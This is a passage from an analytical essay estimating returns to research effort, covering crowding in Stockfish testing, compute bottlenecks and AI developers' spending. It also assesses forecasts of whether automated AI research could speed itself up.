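By these figures, doubling the speed of progress would take nearly six times as many tests. φ is about 0.52, so past improvements raise the absolute gain from each later test. On machine-learning benchmarks, Besiroglu also found strong crowding and some help from past progress.

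The usual 95% range for λ is 0.24 to 0.55, which excludes both 1 (no crowding) and the patent average of 0.2. That range may be too narrow. The estimate is five standard errors above zero, which would normally give a p-value far below 0.0001, but a direct test of whether λ could be zero gave 0.004. If the test better reflects the uncertainty, the standard error is about 0.14 and the range is about 0.13 to 0.66, which includes 0.2 but still excludes 1.

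Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under this model as under one in which tests have no effect. This is evidence for the model, but they describe it as weaker than they would like and think a different specification could overturn it.

λ can be separated from β here because testing didn't simply rise in step with efficiency, as research effort did with productivity in the US data.

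The Stockfish data also show that dividing one growth rate by the other can be misleading. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. But the division is valid only if growth is steady, and the fitted equation implies that it wasn't. At those rates, the extra tests would raise the growth rate of efficiency by about 9% a year (0.392 × 23%), while the greater difficulty of further improvement would lower it by about 26% (0.476 × 55%). Efficiency was growing much faster than the expansion of testing could sustain, and its growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year. With such a low λ, the slowdown would be gradual, and even close to the steady path the remaining gap would take nearly eight years to halve.

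Reverse causation is a more serious worry. When neural networks arrived in 2020, they may have made many easy improvements possible and attracted people who wanted to try them. Tests and progress would then rise together even if the additional tests achieved little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. The estimate would instead be too low if developers ran more tests whenever progress stalled. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument to remove this bias but didn't find a suitable one. A large donation of computers by someone with no interest in chess would be a suitable instrument.

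The conversion from Elo to efficiency, which a major Stockfish contributor recommended, affects the estimate of r but not that of λ, the crowding parameter. If doubling computation added 80 Elo points instead of 99, the same history would give an r of 1.02. The threshold of 1 gets attention because above it fully automated research could keep accelerating.

It is less clear that a λ of 0.39 measures crowding in the strict sense. Effort here is measured in completed tests, and each test requires both a patch and the computer time to try it. A shortage of computers therefore can't explain the low value in the way it could if effort were a count of programmers, but a shortage of thinking time could. If developers get twice the testing capacity and use it on their second-best ideas, the number of tests doubles but progress doesn't, even though nobody has repeated anyone else's work. Crowding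 could also contribute, because developers who test patches at the same time against the same version may find that their improvements overlap. The daily totals aren't detailed enough to separate these explanations.

### Four fields with one growth figure each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate at which efficiency grew over some years. They paired this rate with the number of people who had published on the subject. The four are computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

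One growth rate can't determine two exponents, so the estimates come from updating a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. The prior for both λ and β had a median of 1 and a very wide spread. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median λ | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | – | 1 (0.08–12.7) | 1 (0.03–37.5) |
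| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 (0.39–11.3) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The data narrow the range for r a great deal and the range for λ much less. Every interval for λ runs from severe crowding to researchers making one another several times as productive. The medians above 1 are not evidence that researchers help one another, because r must be high when efficiency has grown faster than the number of authors, and a prior that treats λ and β alike will then raise λ and lower β.

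Even the figures for r depend heavily on the inputs. The vision count includes only authors who worked on both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was rare in 2012. The resulting r of 1.45 implies that this count grew by almost 90% a year. If all computer vision authors had contributed and their number had grown by 20% a year, r would be about 5. For SAT solvers, the two-year doubling time is inferred from a published statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for chips.

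The four estimates other than Stockfish also measure different things. Epoch AI notes that the vision figure describes the computation needed to train a model, while the reinforcement-learning figure describes how much experience a program needs before it learns. Epoch AI sensibly puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other four, and Stockfish is the only one of the five that is much use for studying crowding.

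### When experiments need compute

Epoch AI adds a caution that applies to all these estimates. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more demanding ideas. If so, a field that adds researchers without adding hardware will progress more slowly than its history suggests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the Jones equation by replacing the number of researchers with a combination of labour (L) and the compute available for experiments (K):

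dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

λ now measures only what happens when people and machines expand together, so it comes closer to crowding in the strict sense. The function F describes how well one input can replace the other. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas,

F = K^γ·L^(1−γ)

and a 1% rise in labour alone raises F by (1−γ)%, however much labour there already is. The more general version has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

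F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour can replace compute fairly easily if σ is above 1, but each is a bottleneck for the other if σ is below 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, γ is 2/3, and λ is 1, so there is no crowding. It then hires more researchers but buys no more chips. The table gives its rate of progress as a multiple of the original rate, before A changes.

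| σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20 | none |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, an economist who counted only researchers would estimate a λ between 0.26 and 0.38 after a doubling of staff, although the true λ is 1. These estimates are close to the Stockfish value and not far from the patent average.

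The first three rows are also hard to tell apart after an ordinary expansion, because they differ by less than a tenth when the staff doubles. They differ by a factor of 13 when it grows a hundredfold. Past data mostly cover small departures from the usual mix of people and machines, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if labour suddenly became abundant.

### Dividing the returns by three

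In the Cobb-Douglas case, if only labour increases, the exponent is (1−γ)·λ instead of λ, and the long-run return is (1−γ)·r. A firm that minimises its costs spends a share γ of its research budget on compute, so γ can be estimated from its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. That makes 1−γ about 1/3 and cuts the return to extra labour to about a third of r. The median for computer vision falls from 1.44 to 0.48, and for reinforcement learning from 1.58 to 0.53.

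How far r falls depends on labour's share of the research budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same formula but gives labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the wider economy. An r of 1.44 would then fall only to 1.01. AI developers' own budgets are the better guide to their research. Those budgets could even understate the importance of compute, since a company that can't get as many chips as it wants will spend less on them than their contribution justifies.

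For the same reason, the threefold cut doesn't apply to SAT solvers or linear programming unless their researchers also spend twice as much on computing as on salaries. It also doesn't apply to an increase in Stockfish tests, because each additional test already includes computer time.

Missing compute can also distort r before any such cut. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates for AI come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to software may have been possible only because of that growth. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels.

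A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the vision data, efficiency grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year and the number of authors at 0.64. Suppose experimental compute doubled every six months, a rate of 1.39, as the compute behind leading models did. With a weight of one-third on labour and two-thirds on compute, total research input grew at 1.14 a year. That lowers r from 1.45, the value with authors as the only input, to 0.81. The return to labour alone is a third of that, or 0.27. If compute had grown only as fast as the number of authors, r would have stayed at 1.45 and the return to labour would be about 0.48.

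*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, goes further and treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra researchers add nothing. Halving the growth of compute then also halves the growth of models' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete. When the paper adds labour in a Cobb-Douglas form, the same compute slowdown still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. The difference is small because of the assumed weights, so it doesn't test whether labour matters.

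### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

There are plausible arguments both ways. With more time to think, researchers can design experiments better and discard bad ideas before running them. But eventually someone has to test whether an idea works, and for a large model that takes a lot of compute.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) chose between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. If the two are good substitutes, a firm should shift strongly towards compute when its price falls relative to wages. In their equation, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute.

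The regression has two versions, each with 27 yearly observations. The simpler one uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other.

The other version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the best current models. Suppose a firm has enough research compute for four such experiments. If its research compute and the size of its leading model both grow tenfold, it can still run only four. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make research compute and training compute more effective by the same proportion. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

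The results conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the rapid growth of models made frontier experiments more expensive. Firms devoted more of their budgets to both. They would spend a larger share on compute as its price fell if it were replacing labour, and a larger share on frontier experiments as they became more expensive if they couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. The developers bought more compute partly because they discovered that larger models worked better, but the simpler regression attributes all of this growth to the fall in price. With a σ of 2.58, halving the relative price of compute should raise compute per employee sixfold. If the discovery accounted for half of that rise, measured in logarithms, σ would be about 1.3.

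The frontier version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds constant the number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs they want to study. Algebraically, their estimate of σ then depends only on headcount. The estimate is high if firms with the same training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive, and near zero if they didn't. But an AI boom raises both salaries and hiring, so the estimate could be near zero even if researchers could replace experiments quite well.

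Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Research compute would then be nine times training compute, rather than a third of it. The two figures may define research differently, and a wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ as long as it is constant. But such a large disagreement about one company in one year casts doubt on the assumption that the ratio was the same at four companies over a decade. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of the Cunningham review, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

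The frontier version has some support from outside the regression. The size of the leading models matters only if researchers can't learn everything from small experiments, and the new optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage on a larger model, so results don't always carry over. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several possible ways round a shortage of compute, including better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and a shift to methods that need less computation. Nobody has measured how much compute these would save. A developer could find out by giving comparable teams different compute budgets and seeing how much each achieved.

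### Newer estimates of the returns

The latest estimate of r is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which measures output mainly by the cost of running a trained model rather than the cost of training it. Efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli compares this with earlier figures, including Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

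Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of efficiency, for which published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest estimate, which Tadepalli gives as 0.09 a year, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Using that estimate alone would give an r of about 0.1. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency figures in April 2024.

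Tadepalli states that the model does not include experimental compute. The paper does use a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but that value describes how well some research tasks can replace others and comes from models of the whole economy, so it isn't further evidence on whether people can replace experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of all research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.19. If experimental compute has grown at the same rate and accounts for two-thirds of spending, combined inputs grow at a logarithmic rate of 1.08 a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 falls to 0.85. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the return to labour alone is then 0.28.

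Both methods assume steady growth, the condition that failed for Stockfish. If AI research had the same λ and β as Stockfish, and staff were the only input, the true r would be 0.83 although the division gives 1.07, and the growth rate of efficiency would be falling by about a tenth of its level each year. Nobody could detect such a decline, because published growth rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The newer estimates also rely on trends, so they can't separate λ from β or measure the amount of crowding in AI research.

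## Inputs and results at AI developers since 2023

The leading AI developers have increased their research budgets several times over since 2023. Their models have improved faster than before, but not several times faster. On most scales used to measure improvement, each further gain has therefore cost more to find. The size of the increase depends on the scale, and estimates of efficiency differ widely.

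### What developers put in

Total staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues take this range from Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 and Whitfill and Wu's for 2022 to 2024. NeurIPS submissions grew far more slowly, at 18% a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public.

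Many employees of AI developers don't do research. In Epoch AI's study of job postings, the growth in openings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Epoch AI also warns that companies don't count their staff consistently. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than the headcount, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

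These totals include the cost of running models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to separate the two:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 |
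| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 |

The last row is an estimate that includes employees' use of Claude for any purpose. It may still understate the growth of research compute, because a dollar usually buys more computation each year.

The compute used in the final training runs of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, but Cunningham and colleagues note that figures since 2024 are scarce. They assume that total research inputs triple each year. Tripling is a reasonable approximation for 2023 to 2025, but probably too low for Anthropic in 2026.

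### What came out

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate is 14 points a year.

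METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It doubled every 89 days from 2024, though METR later lowered recent values by up to 20%, and other estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR is now running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and an Anthropic model had reached that level by spring 2026.

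Single benchmarks become too easy even sooner. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

None of these results looks like a slowdown.

### How much cheaper training has become

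Better scores come partly from larger training runs, so a study of ideas has to estimate how much algorithms contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that were tested on the same collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They then let each unit of size and text become more effective every year, and estimated the rate that best fitted the results.

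One estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Later estimates are mostly higher. The last column below divides each growth rate by the growth rate of research inputs, assuming the inputs triple every year. The result is r if growth is steady.

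| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (initial training only) | about 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 (all stages of training) | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | about 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.6 (0 to 3.6) |
| Ho, 2026 (all stages of training) | 10 times | 2.1 |
| Catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Part of the disagreement is about which stages of training to include. Ho and colleagues studied initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step, which have brought large gains since 2024.

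Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Later developers know the target is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. These advantages help a company match a two-year-old model with a hundredth of the compute, but the same savings may not help anyone build a better model than the current best. Catch-up figures are therefore a poor choice for A in a study of how hard new records are to set.

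The estimates also depend on how much of the improvement the analyst credits to compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 ECI points. If so, the recent rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year. If training runs kept growing at their earlier rate, they supplied a factor of four or five, leaving a factor of 2 to 2.5 for algorithms.

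But models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms, so the comparison may overstate the effect of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth only 9 points, the same 15 points would be equivalent to 46 times the compute, and algorithms would account for a factor of about 10. This modest change in one slope moves the estimate from the bottom of the table nearly to the catch-up figures.

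### Gains that grow with the size of the model

A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

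They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer from an LSTM (the kind of network that transformers replaced), made the model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the combined improvement, at 21.7 times.

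Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiple at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
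| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on how much compute a developer has. A developer with a tiny budget would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than it would have gained from better chips.

The total is the least certain part of the study, because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the study extrapolates to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM's results. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the gains that depend on scale still made up most of the total.

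Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found little sign of it. In an appendix, they describe changes in the scaling exponents as negligible. But their data came from many different laboratories, which makes such an effect harder to see than in a controlled experiment. They also warned that their extrapolation ignored scale, and that no two models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

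If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. An economist who used the LSTM as the reference would credit that year's researchers with progress that came from buying more chips, and would overestimate r.

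### Cheap to train, expensive to discover

Efficiency estimates measure the cost of training a model once the methods are known. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 by 2026, but we can infer little from this about what it cost to find the improvements.

Discovery seems to take most of the research compute. OpenAI's 90% share for experiments in 2024 is apparently not unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. "Experiments" here covers all training that didn't directly shape a released model, including failed runs and routine tests.

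Suppose a developer spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final training run. If efficiency triples in a year, anyone who knows the recipe can train the same model for $33 million. But the developer may have to spend $2.7 billion on experiments to find an equally large improvement for its next model. A fall in the cost of training a given model therefore doesn't show that AI research is getting easier, because the cost of finding the next improvement can triple over the same period.

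### Research productivity on three scales

Suppose research effort and efficiency each triple every year, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The table compares progress in a given year with progress two years earlier, when research effort was one-ninth as large.

| How we count progress | Change in yearly progress | Change in progress per unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| Index points, steady at 15 a year | none | down 9-fold |
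| Index points, rising from 8 to 15 a year | up 1.9-fold | down 4.7-fold |
| Task length, in doublings | none | down 9-fold |
| Task length, in minutes | up 64-fold | up 7-fold |
| Efficiency, in percentage growth | none | down 9-fold |
| Efficiency, in multiples of its starting level | up 9-fold | none |

So the same history can show research becoming much less productive, equally productive or much more so. The same dispute arose over whether to measure growth in corn yields in percentages or bushels, but the numbers are far larger here because AI has grown so much faster.

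With progress measured as proportional growth, as it has been so far, research productivity fell five- to ninefold in two years. (Index points count as a proportional measure because the same gain in points corresponds to the same multiple of compute.) That is 54% to 67% a year, more than twice as fast as the steepest decline in Besiroglu's thesis. The fall comes entirely from growth in effort, because proportional progress was steady or rising.

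Counting gains in minutes rather than doublings also makes some sense. A customer who wants a model to do a week's work may not care that going from one hour to two and going from 20 hours to 40 are each one doubling. For that customer, a unit of research now yields more than it used to, even though each doubling takes more research.

### Shrinking gains on a nearly finished test

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that returns to AI research are diminishing, using a chart of two series. Yearly spending on AI research and development rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. These figures imply that a dollar of research bought about 21 times less progress in 2025 than in 2021.

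The 100% ceiling on MMLU scores could explain most of the fall in gains. A model that improves from 44% to 60.1% gains 16.1 points and removes 29% of its errors, while one that improves from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but removes 30%. Measured by the share of errors removed, progress in this example hasn't slowed, and the 21-fold decline shrinks to about 4.8-fold, which matches the rise in spending.

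The spending series also has problems. It combines figures from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey for different years, and ends with a projection. PitchBook and CB Insights are best known for tracking investment in companies, which differs from research spending. Much of the money invested in AI companies pays for serving customers or building applications, neither of which is meant to raise MMLU scores.

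El Louadi pairs this chart with another that shows smooth progress since 2012 and no sudden acceleration. He calculated the second chart's line from the growth of training compute, using a scaling law, rather than from measured results, so it would look smooth whatever had happened to algorithms.

El Louadi's conclusion that progress has required rapidly growing inputs is still correct, and Anthropic's accounts support it much better than MMLU does. But he also treats rising costs as refuting the idea that AI could speed up its own development. This doesn't follow, because companies also spend more on research when they expect higher returns, and growing budgets alone don't show whether each dollar achieves less.

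### Why these totals can't reveal crowding

The recent speed-up is not enough to estimate λ, because the yearly gain also depends on β. Effort rose about ninefold in two years and the yearly gain in index points rose 1.9-fold. Ignoring β, this gives a λ of 0.29, close to the average from patents. But if the technology also advanced ninefold over those two years, the Jones equation requires only that λ minus β equal 0.29. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.11 fits the data, and so does a λ of 1, which would mean no crowding, with a β of 0.71.

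A breakthrough could also have caused the speed-up. Developers learned around 2024 to train models to reason at length, and this might have raised scores just as quickly with half the staff. In that case, even a λ of zero would fit the figures.

The totals also don't show how much work rival developers duplicate. The index tracks the best model in the world, while several companies pay for research and keep many of their results secret. If four of them separately discover the same trick, the index rises once, but total effort includes all four projects. If each company instead finds something different and the others copy it within months, their combined research might involve little waste, even though spending and scores could be the same as in the first case.

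Experiments that give teams different budgets would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for doubling both is the most direct evidence about λ. If managers expected progress to be 60% faster, λ inside the company would be about 0.7. However, managers could only guess how often rival companies were running the same experiments.

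## Automated researchers working in parallel

A developer that automates AI research can expand its workforce by running more copies of a model, up to the limit of its computers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) roughly estimates that limit for a hypothetical company with 1,000 human researchers and computers that perform 10^21 operations a second. It assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15. If the model uses computation as efficiently as a brain does, the computers can do the work of a million people, or a thousand for each human researcher. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take more than 140 years.

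With such a large jump, small differences in λ have large effects:

| λ | A thousand times the researchers multiplies progress by | Time needed for what used to be a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 16 | 23 days |
| 0.7 | 126 | 3 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 hours |

The patent average is 0.2, and the Stockfish estimate is close to 0.4. The table assumes that the copies are as good as the people they join, and gives the speed of progress before the technology has had time to advance. It also assumes that λ stays constant over a range no study has covered, because no field has ever suddenly grown a thousandfold.

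### More copies or faster ones

The same computers could run fewer copies, each thinking faster. In Forethought's main scenario, 30 copies replace each researcher and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the labour. The formula for the resulting speed-up is

(increase in number)^(0.5 × λ) × (increase in speed)^0.5

The 0.5 is the weight on labour, and the other half is on compute for experiments, which stays fixed. λ applies only to the number of copies, because a researcher who works faster doesn't get in anyone else's way.

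| Use of the computers | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many researchers, at human speed | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast | 7.7 | 11 | 15 |
| The same number, each 900 times as fast | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Forethought uses a λ of 0.6, so its formula gives a 15-fold speed-up. If λ is 0.2 instead, the speed-up is about half as large, and nearly all of it comes from faster thinking. Crowding therefore matters less if developers can make their models fast. But speed has limits, because a language model produces its words one after another and faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

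AI tools already speed up individual researchers. METR (2026) estimates the speedup for a case in which researchers at Anthropic produce eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the estimate is √8, or 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, coding takes an eighth as long and the rest takes the same time as before, so research is only 1.8 times as fast.

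To gain as much from hiring as from making all its existing staff work 2.8 times faster, a company would need 8 times the staff if λ is 0.5, and 181 times the staff if λ is 0.2.

### When progress would speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. They point out that a feedback loop alone doesn't meet this definition. Most technologies help to improve themselves in some way, and AI has long done so.

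The Jones equation shows how strong the loop has to be. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers run twice as many copies, so research effort S is proportional to the technology level A. The equation then becomes

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and by 2^(−β), because further improvement is harder. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because with the exponents estimated for Stockfish, each doubling would reduce the growth rate by about 6%.

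Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI probably meets the condition. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, faster than the growth in the research effort behind it. In Forethought's later model, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25. Labour has a weight of only a half, so the value compared with β is 0.3, and the condition holds by a small margin. Each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the one before.

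If even this slight acceleration never stopped, the equation would give infinitely good software after about 11 months. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would make progress about eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take 11 days. Each later doubling would be shorter, and all of them together would take about 11 months. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.25, each doubling would take 3.5% longer than the last, so software would never become infinitely good.

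Since software can't improve without limit, Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling. Starting from Forethought's median of 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, and progress then slows. After running the model many times with different inputs, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress.

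If r stays the same, more crowding (a lower λ) makes an acceleration gentler but not less likely, because β is then lower too. For example, if r is 1.2 and we leave out compute, each doubling of software speeds up progress by 7% when λ is 0.6 and by 2% when λ is 0.2.

A low λ could even strengthen the acceleration if better software makes each AI faster instead of making copies more numerous. Speed avoids crowding, so its exponent is 1. With r still at 1.2, each doubling would speed up progress by 41% if λ is 0.6 and by 78% if λ is 0.2. If extra people added little in the past, the field advanced with little added effective effort, so its problems can't be getting harder quickly. This argument depends on a reliable estimate of r, and it leaves out the need for experiments and the limits to speed.

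### How forecasters choose their numbers

Forethought admits in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for its λ of 0.6. Its simulations vary the combined exponent on parallel labour, λ times labour's weight, from 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's weight is a half, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. That range includes the Stockfish estimate and some values above 1, at which researchers help one another, but it excludes the patent average.

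AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will surpass the best people at almost every mental task. Its exponent for adding coders in parallel is about 0.5. The model combines the coders' work with experimental compute, using an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so a shortage of either holds back progress somewhat more than in Forethought's formula. In informal discussions of such models, forecasters have suggested medians of 0.4 and 0.55 for the parallel exponent and conceded that there is little evidence for a precise value.

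One way to check an estimate of λ is to translate it into speed. If λ is 0.4 from one researcher to 1,000, then 1,000 average researchers achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any real AI company. But the same λ also implies that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is quite plausible. So λ is probably higher for the first hundred researchers than for the next 900, as in the example with ten approaches. The forecasts depend on its value for workforces of a thousand to a million, where it could be lower still.

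Forethought's value for r involves as much judgement as its value for λ. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision data) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other later stages bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
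| No larger computers on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

Small changes to this chain reverse its conclusion. Without the first adjustment, which doubles r, the final value would be about 0.6. The allowance for fixed compute cuts r by only a quarter. A cut of two-thirds, which developers' own budgets suggest, would bring the final value down to about 0.5. But if easy gains last longer than Forethought assumes, the final value would be well above 1.2.

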